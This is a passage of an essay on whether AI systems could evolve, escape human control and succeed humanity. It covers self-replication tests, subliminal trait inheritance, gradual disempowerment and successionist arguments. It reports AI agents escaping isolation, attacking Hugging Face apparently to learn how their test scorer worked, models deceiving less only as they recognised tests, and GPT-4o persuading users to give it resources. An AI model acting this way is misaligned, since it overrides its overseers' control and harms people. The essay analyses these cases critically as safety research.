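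Running the copy is harder, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold it. The companies that rent out such chips could therefore enforce a rule about copying large models, but they could do little about models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Many breeders

In a July reply in PNAS, Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, with dangerous results, but denies that current techniques are bringing this close. He had already made this case at greater length in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

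The three authors had objected that domestication assumes central control, whereas thousands of users and hobbyists now copy and modify AI models. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't need central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and medieval wheat and dogs were still domesticated. He adds that breeders who want different things make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. Any users who breed AI systems to be addictive or to attack computers are, in his view, like tobacco companies, which design addictive cigarettes on purpose.

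The comparison to breeding is a good reply to the claim that decentralised selection must be blind. It is less reassuring about safety, because the danger depends on the worst breeder rather than the average one. A person who breeds a vicious dog endangers the neighbours, but someone who builds a dangerous AI system could copy it in minutes and send it anywhere, putting far more people at risk.

Boudry also rejects the link between greater intelligence and resistance to control. For decades, programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength without making them harder to switch off. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so playing better would not help it escape human control. A more general agent might be able to use its programming skill to escape.

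Breeders sometimes change traits they weren't selecting for. When Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia bred foxes for tameness from 1959, some of the later foxes also had floppy ears and white patches. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems become more resistant to control as they become more able, because the examples of cows and chess programs can't settle the question.

Boudry argues that selection now works against deception, because developers retrain models that deceive people so that later releases do so less. He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who finds that competition to release models has also encouraged companies to build better tools for aligning them, or making them do what people intend. Section 6 described a case of this selection in which deception fell sharply in tests, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Developers do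 select against the deception they detect, but some may go undetected.

### Would escaped AI be like malware?

If some AI systems did go feral, Boudry thinks an arms race would follow, like the one between programmers who write new computer viruses and defenders who update their software. Neither side has won that one in decades. Similarly, he says, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He would use obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones.

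The record of malware is encouraging, but malware mostly doesn't evolve by itself. People write each improvement, so attackers and defenders work at about the same speed. An AI that could find new weaknesses without a programmer might improve much faster, though the defenders would have AI as well.

Parasites have a more mixed record. Biologists think a fungus that people spread around the world, partly by trading live animals, has helped wipe out about 90 species of amphibian. Parasites that have lived with a host for a long time tend to leave some hosts alive, but these amphibians had never been exposed to the fungus. Boudry notes that our ancestors drove many large animals to extinction, but answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders.

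### Precaution and rare failures

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, which they quote, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think society could collapse.

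This goes well beyond the Rio Declaration, which calls only for cost-effective measures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can kill people too. His example is nuclear power, which countries rejected for fear of radiation while they kept burning coal and other fuels that polluted the air. But he accepts that a catastrophe might justify a special rule, and he endorses a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Few useful products need that ability, so even the Rio version would support this ban, though it would not obviously support a halt to AI development in general.

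The reply also argues that breeding can go wrong even if people stay in charge. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by testing their outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a system with that rate would pass them all 5% of the time. If people gave it 100 million tasks a day, it could fail 30,000 of them.

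Boudry again answers that farmers managed without understanding genes (section 6). But a dangerous bull is only one animal, while developers release the same model to millions of people, so they need to know about failures far too rare for a farmer to care about.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the pattern fools birds, so the deception helps its genes spread. He says that a model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives people. That claim is too strong. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users missed it (section 6), so at least one model stayed in use because of how it made people feel. This feedback is much weaker than in moths.

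Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that the threat is near. One reports that AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and the other that language models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues say this copying didn't result from evolution but would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. In April they had written that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. That statement is compatible with the preprints if full self-replication includes being able to keep finding electricity and computers indefinitely, which no laboratory has shown.

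### From a warning to a threshold

Nobody had yet said how a regulator would recognise an evolving AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that inspectors look at the whole system around a model and check it for five properties:

- It can start copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
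- It can change these by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging them.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as a benchmark, sales or success at evading filters.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Inspecting the whole system reveals changes that testing only the underlying model would miss, because a model can stay the same while everything around it evolves. Rana and Singh cite a 2026 system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works.

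For agents that could have a large impact, they want developers to keep lineage records listing the prompts, memories and adapters each version inherited. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and before release developers would test whether the agent shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

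These rules are clear, but they are prohibitions, not the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. Epidemiologists measure the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below one. Regulators might use a similar measure, the average number of further copies that each copy of an agent starts without human approval. For commercial agents, that number should currently be zero, and anything higher would be a warning, even if it were well below one.

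### Copying

Brooks writes in Open Forum that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. He is right in Lewontin's broad sense, since people copy models, the copies vary, and some versions are more likely than others to be reused. But the ecosystem scenario requires AI systems to do the copying themselves.

The best public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute tests models on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to do to copy themselves across the internet. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

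A system would have to complete all of these separate tasks in a row. If it needed five steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute also found these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. That judgement may already be out of date, because the models of 2026 are much more capable.

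The institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The preprint that reports copying without explicit prompting doesn't necessarily contradict this. Researchers can give a model a goal that copying would help it achieve without telling it to copy, but that is different from a model starting to copy itself during ordinary work.

An earlier laboratory study drew more alarming headlines. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, a model from Meta copied itself in 50% of trials and one from Alibaba in 90%, and the researchers called this a crucial step towards AI outsmarting humans. But there were only ten trials, and copying isn't a sign of intelligence, since Tierra's first program copied itself with just 80 instructions.

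Keeping copies running is harder than making them. If the chips for one copy cost $5 an hour to rent, that copy would have to earn or steal $120 a day to keep running. A thousand copies would need $120,000 a day, and they would have to get it without their owners or the police noticing. Bodmer's standard was complete replication without human help, and no AI system is known to have come close to meeting it outside a laboratory.

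### Heredity and variation

The evidence that models inherit traits is much better. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most of the family relationships arise when someone fine-tunes a published model, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were versions that store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 had offspring.

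The researchers treated each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two siblings were more alike than a parent and child, which is unusual for organisms that reproduce asexually.

Suppose that a model has ten features and that each model fine-tuned from it changes one at random. Each fine-tuned model shares nine features with its parent, but two siblings usually share only eight, because they changed different ones. If every developer instead makes the same change, such as dropping support for French, the siblings share all ten features with each other but still only nine with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that AI models mutate quickly and mostly in particular directions.

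This supports Boudry, because people are choosing the changes. However, the study measured descriptions of models, not their behaviour, and developers often copy or automatically generate these descriptions. The stronger evidence for heredity is that a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that voluntary lineage records would work. Descendants tended to have shorter documentation than their ancestors, and their licences became more permissive, sometimes departing from the original model's terms. If developers already lose or ignore this information when they have little reason to hide it, regulators can't expect complete records from developers who have a reason to hide it.

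Models can also inherit traits that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats, and it sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of such a response: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and generally found it only when both models started from the same base model.

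The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it adds a small set of new weights instead of adjusting all the old ones. If so, the effect is narrower than it first seemed. That would be only slightly reassuring, because LoRA is popular with the hobbyists and small companies that make many of these models. A breeder who checked the training data for an unwanted trait would find only numbers, so a record of which model produced the data would be more useful.

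### Who decides which models survive?

Developers still do most of the selection among the most capable AI models, as breeders do among animals. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. In a study of models on Hugging Face, the most downloaded was a filter that detects explicit images, while the one most often modified to make new models was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. In both cases, people chose the model for their own purposes, without asking the original developer.

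Present AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions with human help at every stage. People copy the models, make most of the changes and decide which versions to keep, so these systems fit the breeder scenario. The evidence doesn't show how long it would take them to move out of that scenario, since a single system that could pay for its own computers would need much less human help.

### The break-ins of 2026

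In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, and described the agents' behaviour as self-preservation and replication. But METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Agents trained to get high scores could behave this way without any drive to survive or multiply.

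Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In a sense the package spread to other people's computers, but the model did not.

For evolution to have begun, some agents would have had to start others that inherited their traits, kept running after the test ended and differed in how well they survived. As of early October 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have founded such a lineage. But hundreds of agents in these incidents got past the barriers their developers had built, so Boudry's claim that AI systems have been under "total domestication" for their whole existence is now hard to accept.

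People can take days to notice what AI agents have done. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a single program had escaped on 13 July and the number of copies had doubled every day, there would have been 128 by 20 July.

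## Is replacement the only outcome, and is it inevitable?

Step 5 of the succession argument, that machines will displace humans, leaves out the possibility that one lineage loses its independence without dying out. This happened to a bacterium that began to live inside another single-celled organism, an archaeon, roughly two billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria that now supply energy to the cells of animals and plants.

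John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry collected such cases in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), long before Szathmáry helped write the 2026 warning about evolvable AI. A major transition is an evolutionary change in how living things pass on information, or in what counts as an individual. The origin of language was a transition in information, since it didn't merge people into a larger organism. When a transition did create a new kind of individual, the earlier units usually survived inside it:

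| Earlier unit | Larger individual | What the earlier unit gave up |
|---|---|---|
| separate genes | chromosome | copying themselves independently |
| free-living bacterium | cell with a nucleus | most of its genes |
| single cells | animal or plant | for most cells, any descendants that outlive the body |
| solitary insects | colony | for workers, most or all reproduction |

The older ways of life continued too, so there are still free-living bacteria and solitary bees. Mergers are also never quite complete. A cancer, for example, is a line of cells that has gone back to multiplying at the body's expense.

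### Could people and AI become one individual?

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Rainey argues that people and their AI devices could go through such a transition. For selection to act on pairs of partners, the pairs must meet Lewontin's conditions: they must vary, some must leave more offspring pairs than others, and the offspring pairs must resemble their parent pairs. The last condition is the hardest to meet because unrelated partners don't normally reproduce together.

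Rainey answers that the environment can impose the conditions, which he calls ecological scaffolding. His group demonstrated this with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of the two strains. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each survivor to start two new ones, from samples of about 100 cells. When they picked the survivors at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains lasted. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, even though the bacteria had no tendency to cooperate.

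A law could do the same for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their device onto their child's. The devices would then reproduce along with people. If some pairs of person and device had more children than others, selection would act on the pairs and gradually make the partners more dependent on each other. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps on them. He grants that people and hammers have shaped each other too, but a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond.

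Rainey calls these transitions "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law quickly, but evolution under it would be slow. Thirty-five human generations last about 875 years, and no society would let half of its families die out in each one. Heredity would also be weak, because most of the software on a device comes from a company, not the family. If a child's AI keeps a tenth of what made the parents' AI distinctive and updates overwrite the rest, the grandchildren's AI keeps a hundredth, which leaves very little inherited difference for selection to act on. Rainey's main worry is the more immediate risk that a state or a religious group could use the copying rule to put algorithms that serve its interests into every family.

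Rainey and Michael Hochberg took the idea further in a 2025 PNAS paper, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) writes that they compare people's growing dependence on AI with the origins of chromosomes, nucleated cells and multicellular life. Shi adds that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. He sets out five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to a shared system that maintains and revises memories across the human and the machine. He lists the first two as current or common and the last as "not established". A driver may be unable to find her way without a navigation system, but the system isn't part of her mind in this sense.

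### When the partner comes from within

Mitochondria began as separate organisms, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether something a lineage produces can become part of a new individual. A lineage's products usually remain tools or parts of the environment, like a beaver's dam. Some become independent, such as a contagious dog tumour that began as one animal's cells and has since spread from dog to dog as a separate evolving lineage. In laboratory populations of microbes, however, mutant cells that exploited a group have become the group's means of reproduction, much like eggs or seeds.

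Rainey argues that AI could follow several of these courses. A company might keep updating a central system that never reproduces, as companies do with today's language models. Such a system could affect which people have children, but there would be no human–AI offspring for selection to act on. AI systems might instead reproduce on their own and then form a partnership with people. Or AI might pass from parents to children, as in his earlier proposal. In that case, the child's AI has to carry over what the parents' AI had become through living with them, so that the new pair resembles the old one. A child who inherits genes and merely owns some AI would not meet this condition.

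Rainey's example of businesses avoids the problem of slow human generations. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new company and hire people to work with it. Market competition could then favour the human–AI companies that reproduce most reliably. Fast-food chains already do something like this with operating manuals, and they can open a new branch in months. People would keep their jobs there to the extent that they followed the AI's routines. Here too, owners could redesign the system or copy a rival's, so they would control how the companies evolved, as a breeder does, for as long as they paid attention.

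A lineage that survives inside a larger individual can lose a great deal. The archaeon's line supplied the nucleus, which controls the cell, while human mitochondria now have only 37 genes of their own. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondria's position, because selection acting on the whole individual does not depend on which part started the partnership. Blackmore made the same comparison in 2010. Succession is about who controls the future, so a merger in which AI made the decisions would still be succession, even if billions of people lived comfortably inside it.

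### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without a merger or an AI that copies itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't work without them. Companies need staff and customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will no longer depend on people, and voting, striking and consumer choice will have less influence too.

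Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and a general strike halves the work they do. Revenue falls by 40%, so the government has to negotiate. If AI companies later pay nearly all the tax and people's work supplies only 5% of revenue, the same strike cuts revenue by only 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might obey the order.

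Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that killed all its followers used to die with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example of culture that machines help to preserve. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

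When a healthy institution steps in to correct a failing one, it can take on the same problem. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them, so the problem would move from the economy to politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but have little say, from a severe one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They propose measures such as tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

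### Would the owners lose control too?

The main objection is that humans would still own the capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if people stop earning wages and AI systems don't earn any, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The likely result is then an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The essay's guess is that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than a world in which AI is technically aligned and yet everyone loses power.

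Under the selection rule in section 2, a share that starts at zero stays at zero, however fast it would otherwise grow. AI systems that can't own anything can't accumulate a growing share of the world's wealth, so this disagreement depends heavily on whether the law lets them own property. But an owner can keep the title to her property and still lose control of it if an AI makes every decision and she can't tell whether it is serving her. The objection is also little comfort to most people, who own few company shares and would lose their influence in either case.

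A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, under the heading *Gradual disempowerment*, asked why politicians wouldn't win elections by promising to stop the process. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few company and government leaders who matter would see the danger coming, especially with honest AI advisers, and could agree to avoid it.

One of the paper's six authors replied to this kind of argument in the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. If several small states were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author wasn't sure which. The important question, in the author's view, is whether collective problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together, and no experiment has settled it.

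A gradual process gives people time to respond, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problems are clearer. Waiting is reasonable when a problem doesn't affect people's ability to respond, but it is riskier here because people respond partly through strikes and elections, which would gradually stop working.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the scenario contains feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People in it move towards disaster without seriously resisting, which is not how people have usually reacted to great changes. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and give reasons why resistance might fail. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be. English kings lost most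 of their power through a civil war and a revolution, and everyone involved knew they were in a struggle.

### Bostrom's case for global control

All these outcomes depend on competition that nobody can stop. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines where such competition might lead if minds ran as software and could be copied. In one scenario, minds that only work crowd out those that also spend time on music, friendship or jokes. In another, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until a highly productive economy contains nobody who is conscious. Evolution would still produce complex and intelligent things but would have removed everything that people value.

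Suppose all minds earn a 10% annual return on their wealth. Hard workers reinvest all of it, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. The others spend a fifth of their return on enjoying life, so theirs grows by 8%. If the hard workers start with 1% of all wealth, their share follows the selection rule and passes half after about 250 years. This happens even if the others do nothing wrong, and their own wealth grows the whole time.

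A tax of one-fifth on the hard workers' returns would cut their growth to 8% and hold the shares steady. But if one country refused to collect the tax, the hard workers could move there and grow at 10%. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is a worldwide policy that changes which kinds of being prosper. This would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that may otherwise have no solution. A bad one would be very hard to remove because it would have no rivals.

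The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions. In the example, enjoyment is only a disadvantage. If minds that rest and make friends also have better ideas, their returns might be higher and the disadvantage might vanish. Countries have also cooperated on some global problems without a world government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out was not to their advantage. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI, since industry soon had affordable substitutes for the chemicals. But like those chemicals, the most advanced chips come from very few companies, so governments would have only a few companies to regulate.

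Hendrycks accepts much of Bostrom's diagnosis but relies on several institutions instead of a single authority. Regulation would work like the tax in the example, by making it expensive to build systems that spread while harming other people. Groups of AI systems would restrain dangerous ones. If this policing takes 2% of each member's computing power, a member that leaves the work to others saves that 2%, so the group must impose a penalty larger than the saving. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang added a remedy for rival states, which would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project meant to achieve dominance. This requires no world government, but a mistaken attack could start a war.

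### What companies did in 2026

Competition weakened an AI company's safety commitment in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, since Anthropic still wanted caution but was no longer willing to put itself at a disadvantage by being cautious alone.

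Companies did then pause some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face (section 7), OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In an August post on its safety work, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Press accounts differ on which incident prompted the September pause.

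These decisions count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI held its model back while Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though Google restricted access at first. But OpenAI acted after visible failures, and its August pause was short. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The effects of selection also take time to appear. If customers and investors move to companies that didn't pause, restraint will become rarer.

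Some company leaders asked for a way out of this position. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

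No agreement so far limits how fast anyone may develop AI. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November, but little had followed by 7 October. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The next day, the New York City Council questioned witnesses from AI companies about the risks.

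### Pressure and fate

A game shows why the missing enforcement matters. Two companies each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

If auditors can detect racing and a regulator fines it 2 points, racing against a company that pauses earns 2 points, less than the 3 for pausing. Racing against another racer earns −1, less than the 0 for pausing. Pausing is then the better choice in both cases, even though the companies are as selfish as before. An accord without penalties leaves the original payoffs almost unchanged. It may still help if the companies actually prefer to pause whenever their rivals do, because then they mainly need to know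 what the others are doing.

A selection pressure, like the extra point for racing alone, makes one outcome more likely unless something offsets it, and people can sometimes offset it. Succession would be inevitable only if people could not take any measure strong enough to do so, and neither Bostrom nor Hendrycks shows this. Bostrom's argument is about what would prevent succession. But nobody has yet put such a measure in place for AI, and without one the pressure can do as much damage as if succession were inevitable.

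Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. The image fits one person better than many competitors, because one company's decision to stay out doesn't stop the others from going in. But competitors' beliefs about one another can change the result. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Likewise, a company that thinks its rivals will never slow down has a reason to race, which gives its rivals the same reason. Outside evaluators could weaken that belief by reporting what each company was doing, but so far only some companies have promised to give them access.

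## Would it be good for machines to succeed us?

Some people think humanity shouldn't prevent succession even if it could. Critics call this view successionism. Most of its defenders care what comes next, and they expect the successors to be wiser or happier than people, or to achieve more.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the view its best-known image, of robots as humanity's children. People inherit genes from their parents, and language, skills and knowledge from their culture. Moravec thought the cultural inheritance had grown so large that robots could continue the human line without any genes. He expected people to live off the robots' work for a time and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him calling such machines "ourselves in more potent form".

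Moravec also described how a living person could join them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain, simulates it in a computer, checks that the simulation behaves the same way and removes the layer. It repeats this until the skull is empty. Moravec held that the patient survives because a person is a pattern, which is the identity claim from section 3 applied to people. If that claim is false, the patient dies and leaves behind a program that has her memories.

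### Sutton's four steps

In 2023 Richard Sutton recorded a talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai, in which he argued that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. At a Toronto conference that summer, he said it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

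1. No government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI systems or humans augmented by AI will take over. None of the four steps in his argument implies that this is good, and he gives separate reasons to welcome it. People have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, so he thinks they should be proud of succeeding. He also sees a great transition from replication to design. Parents can make a child without knowing how a mind works, whereas engineers who do know could change minds deliberately and quickly. He counts design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. He also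 thinks the world is in a "pretty bad" state, which makes him more open to change.

These steps don't depend on natural selection among AI systems. Sutton says future AI systems may not replicate at all, because each could design the next. Bodmer objects that computers can't yet copy themselves, and Boudry and Friederich object that people still breed them, but neither objection affects this argument. The fourth step is a better target, because presidents routinely employ scientists cleverer than they are. Sutton could reply that the gap between people and superintelligent machines would be more like the gap between gorillas and people.

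One of Sutton's own worries implies that selection could still operate in an age of design. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then merges what they learned into its own mind. He warns that the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the mind. If so, whatever was best at taking over minds would spread.

### Shiller's case for extinction

Sutton doesn't say how much better the successors' lives would be, but the philosopher Derek Shiller rests his whole case on this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes they could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and the decay that comes with age. He argues that evolution left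 us with these failings because it promoted our ancestors' survival, not their well-being.

Shiller supports his moral premise with the example of climate change. Most people agree that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. But a climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it produces a different set of people. Those born into the hotter world can't say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it led to worse lives when better ones were possible. Shiller infers that people also have a reason to bring about better lives when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. He adds that if future harms counted and future benefits didn't, morality would rule out most large policies, because nearly all of them do some harm.

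Suppose the Earth's resources could support either 10 billion people whose lives rate 6 out of 10 or 50 billion artificial beings whose lives rate 9. The second world is better in total and on average. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but doesn't claim that it is a duty.

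A voluntary extinction would be hard to complete. Suppose that 99% of 8 billion people agree to it and have one child per couple, while the other 1% refuse and have two. If children share their parents' view, the refusers outnumber everyone else after seven generations. After 33 generations, the first group is down to about one person, but there are still 80 million refusers, more than the "token number" of humans that Shiller would allow to remain for the sake of diversity. Some of the refusers' children would change their minds, but the selection rule in section 2 works against any plan that depends on people choosing not to reproduce.

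Shiller considers whether medicine could improve people instead. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. He answers the objection that struggle gives life depth by saying that designers could include exactly as much struggle as is good for their creations. Both replies assume that the designers know what makes a life go well. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, questions the general claim that posthumanity would be more beneficial, although he regards this claim as the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman.

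### A worthy successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has organized a series of events and interviews around the idea. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life in their place. A WIRED report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives this definition in its account of a 2025 gathering of about 100 people. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a later symposium in New York, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. There Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should hold on to the flame if AI could carry it much further.

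Faggella's definition is demanding, since it excludes any AI that people would not gladly choose. But the AIs people talk to can influence that choice. Kulveit notes that some versions of GPT-4o's character have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. An AI trained to please might pass Faggella's test without being worthy of succeeding us.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon started in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, appeals to physics instead. Verdon builds on Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. He infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Intelligence and technology help matter do this, so one of e/acc's stated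 goals is to speed up the process. Verdon writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Not everyone who admires e/acc wants machines to succeed humans. In a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", as Vox notes, but he also declared that people will always be the masters of technology. For many supporters, e/acc probably means little more than building things faster.

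### Does the universe tell us what to want?

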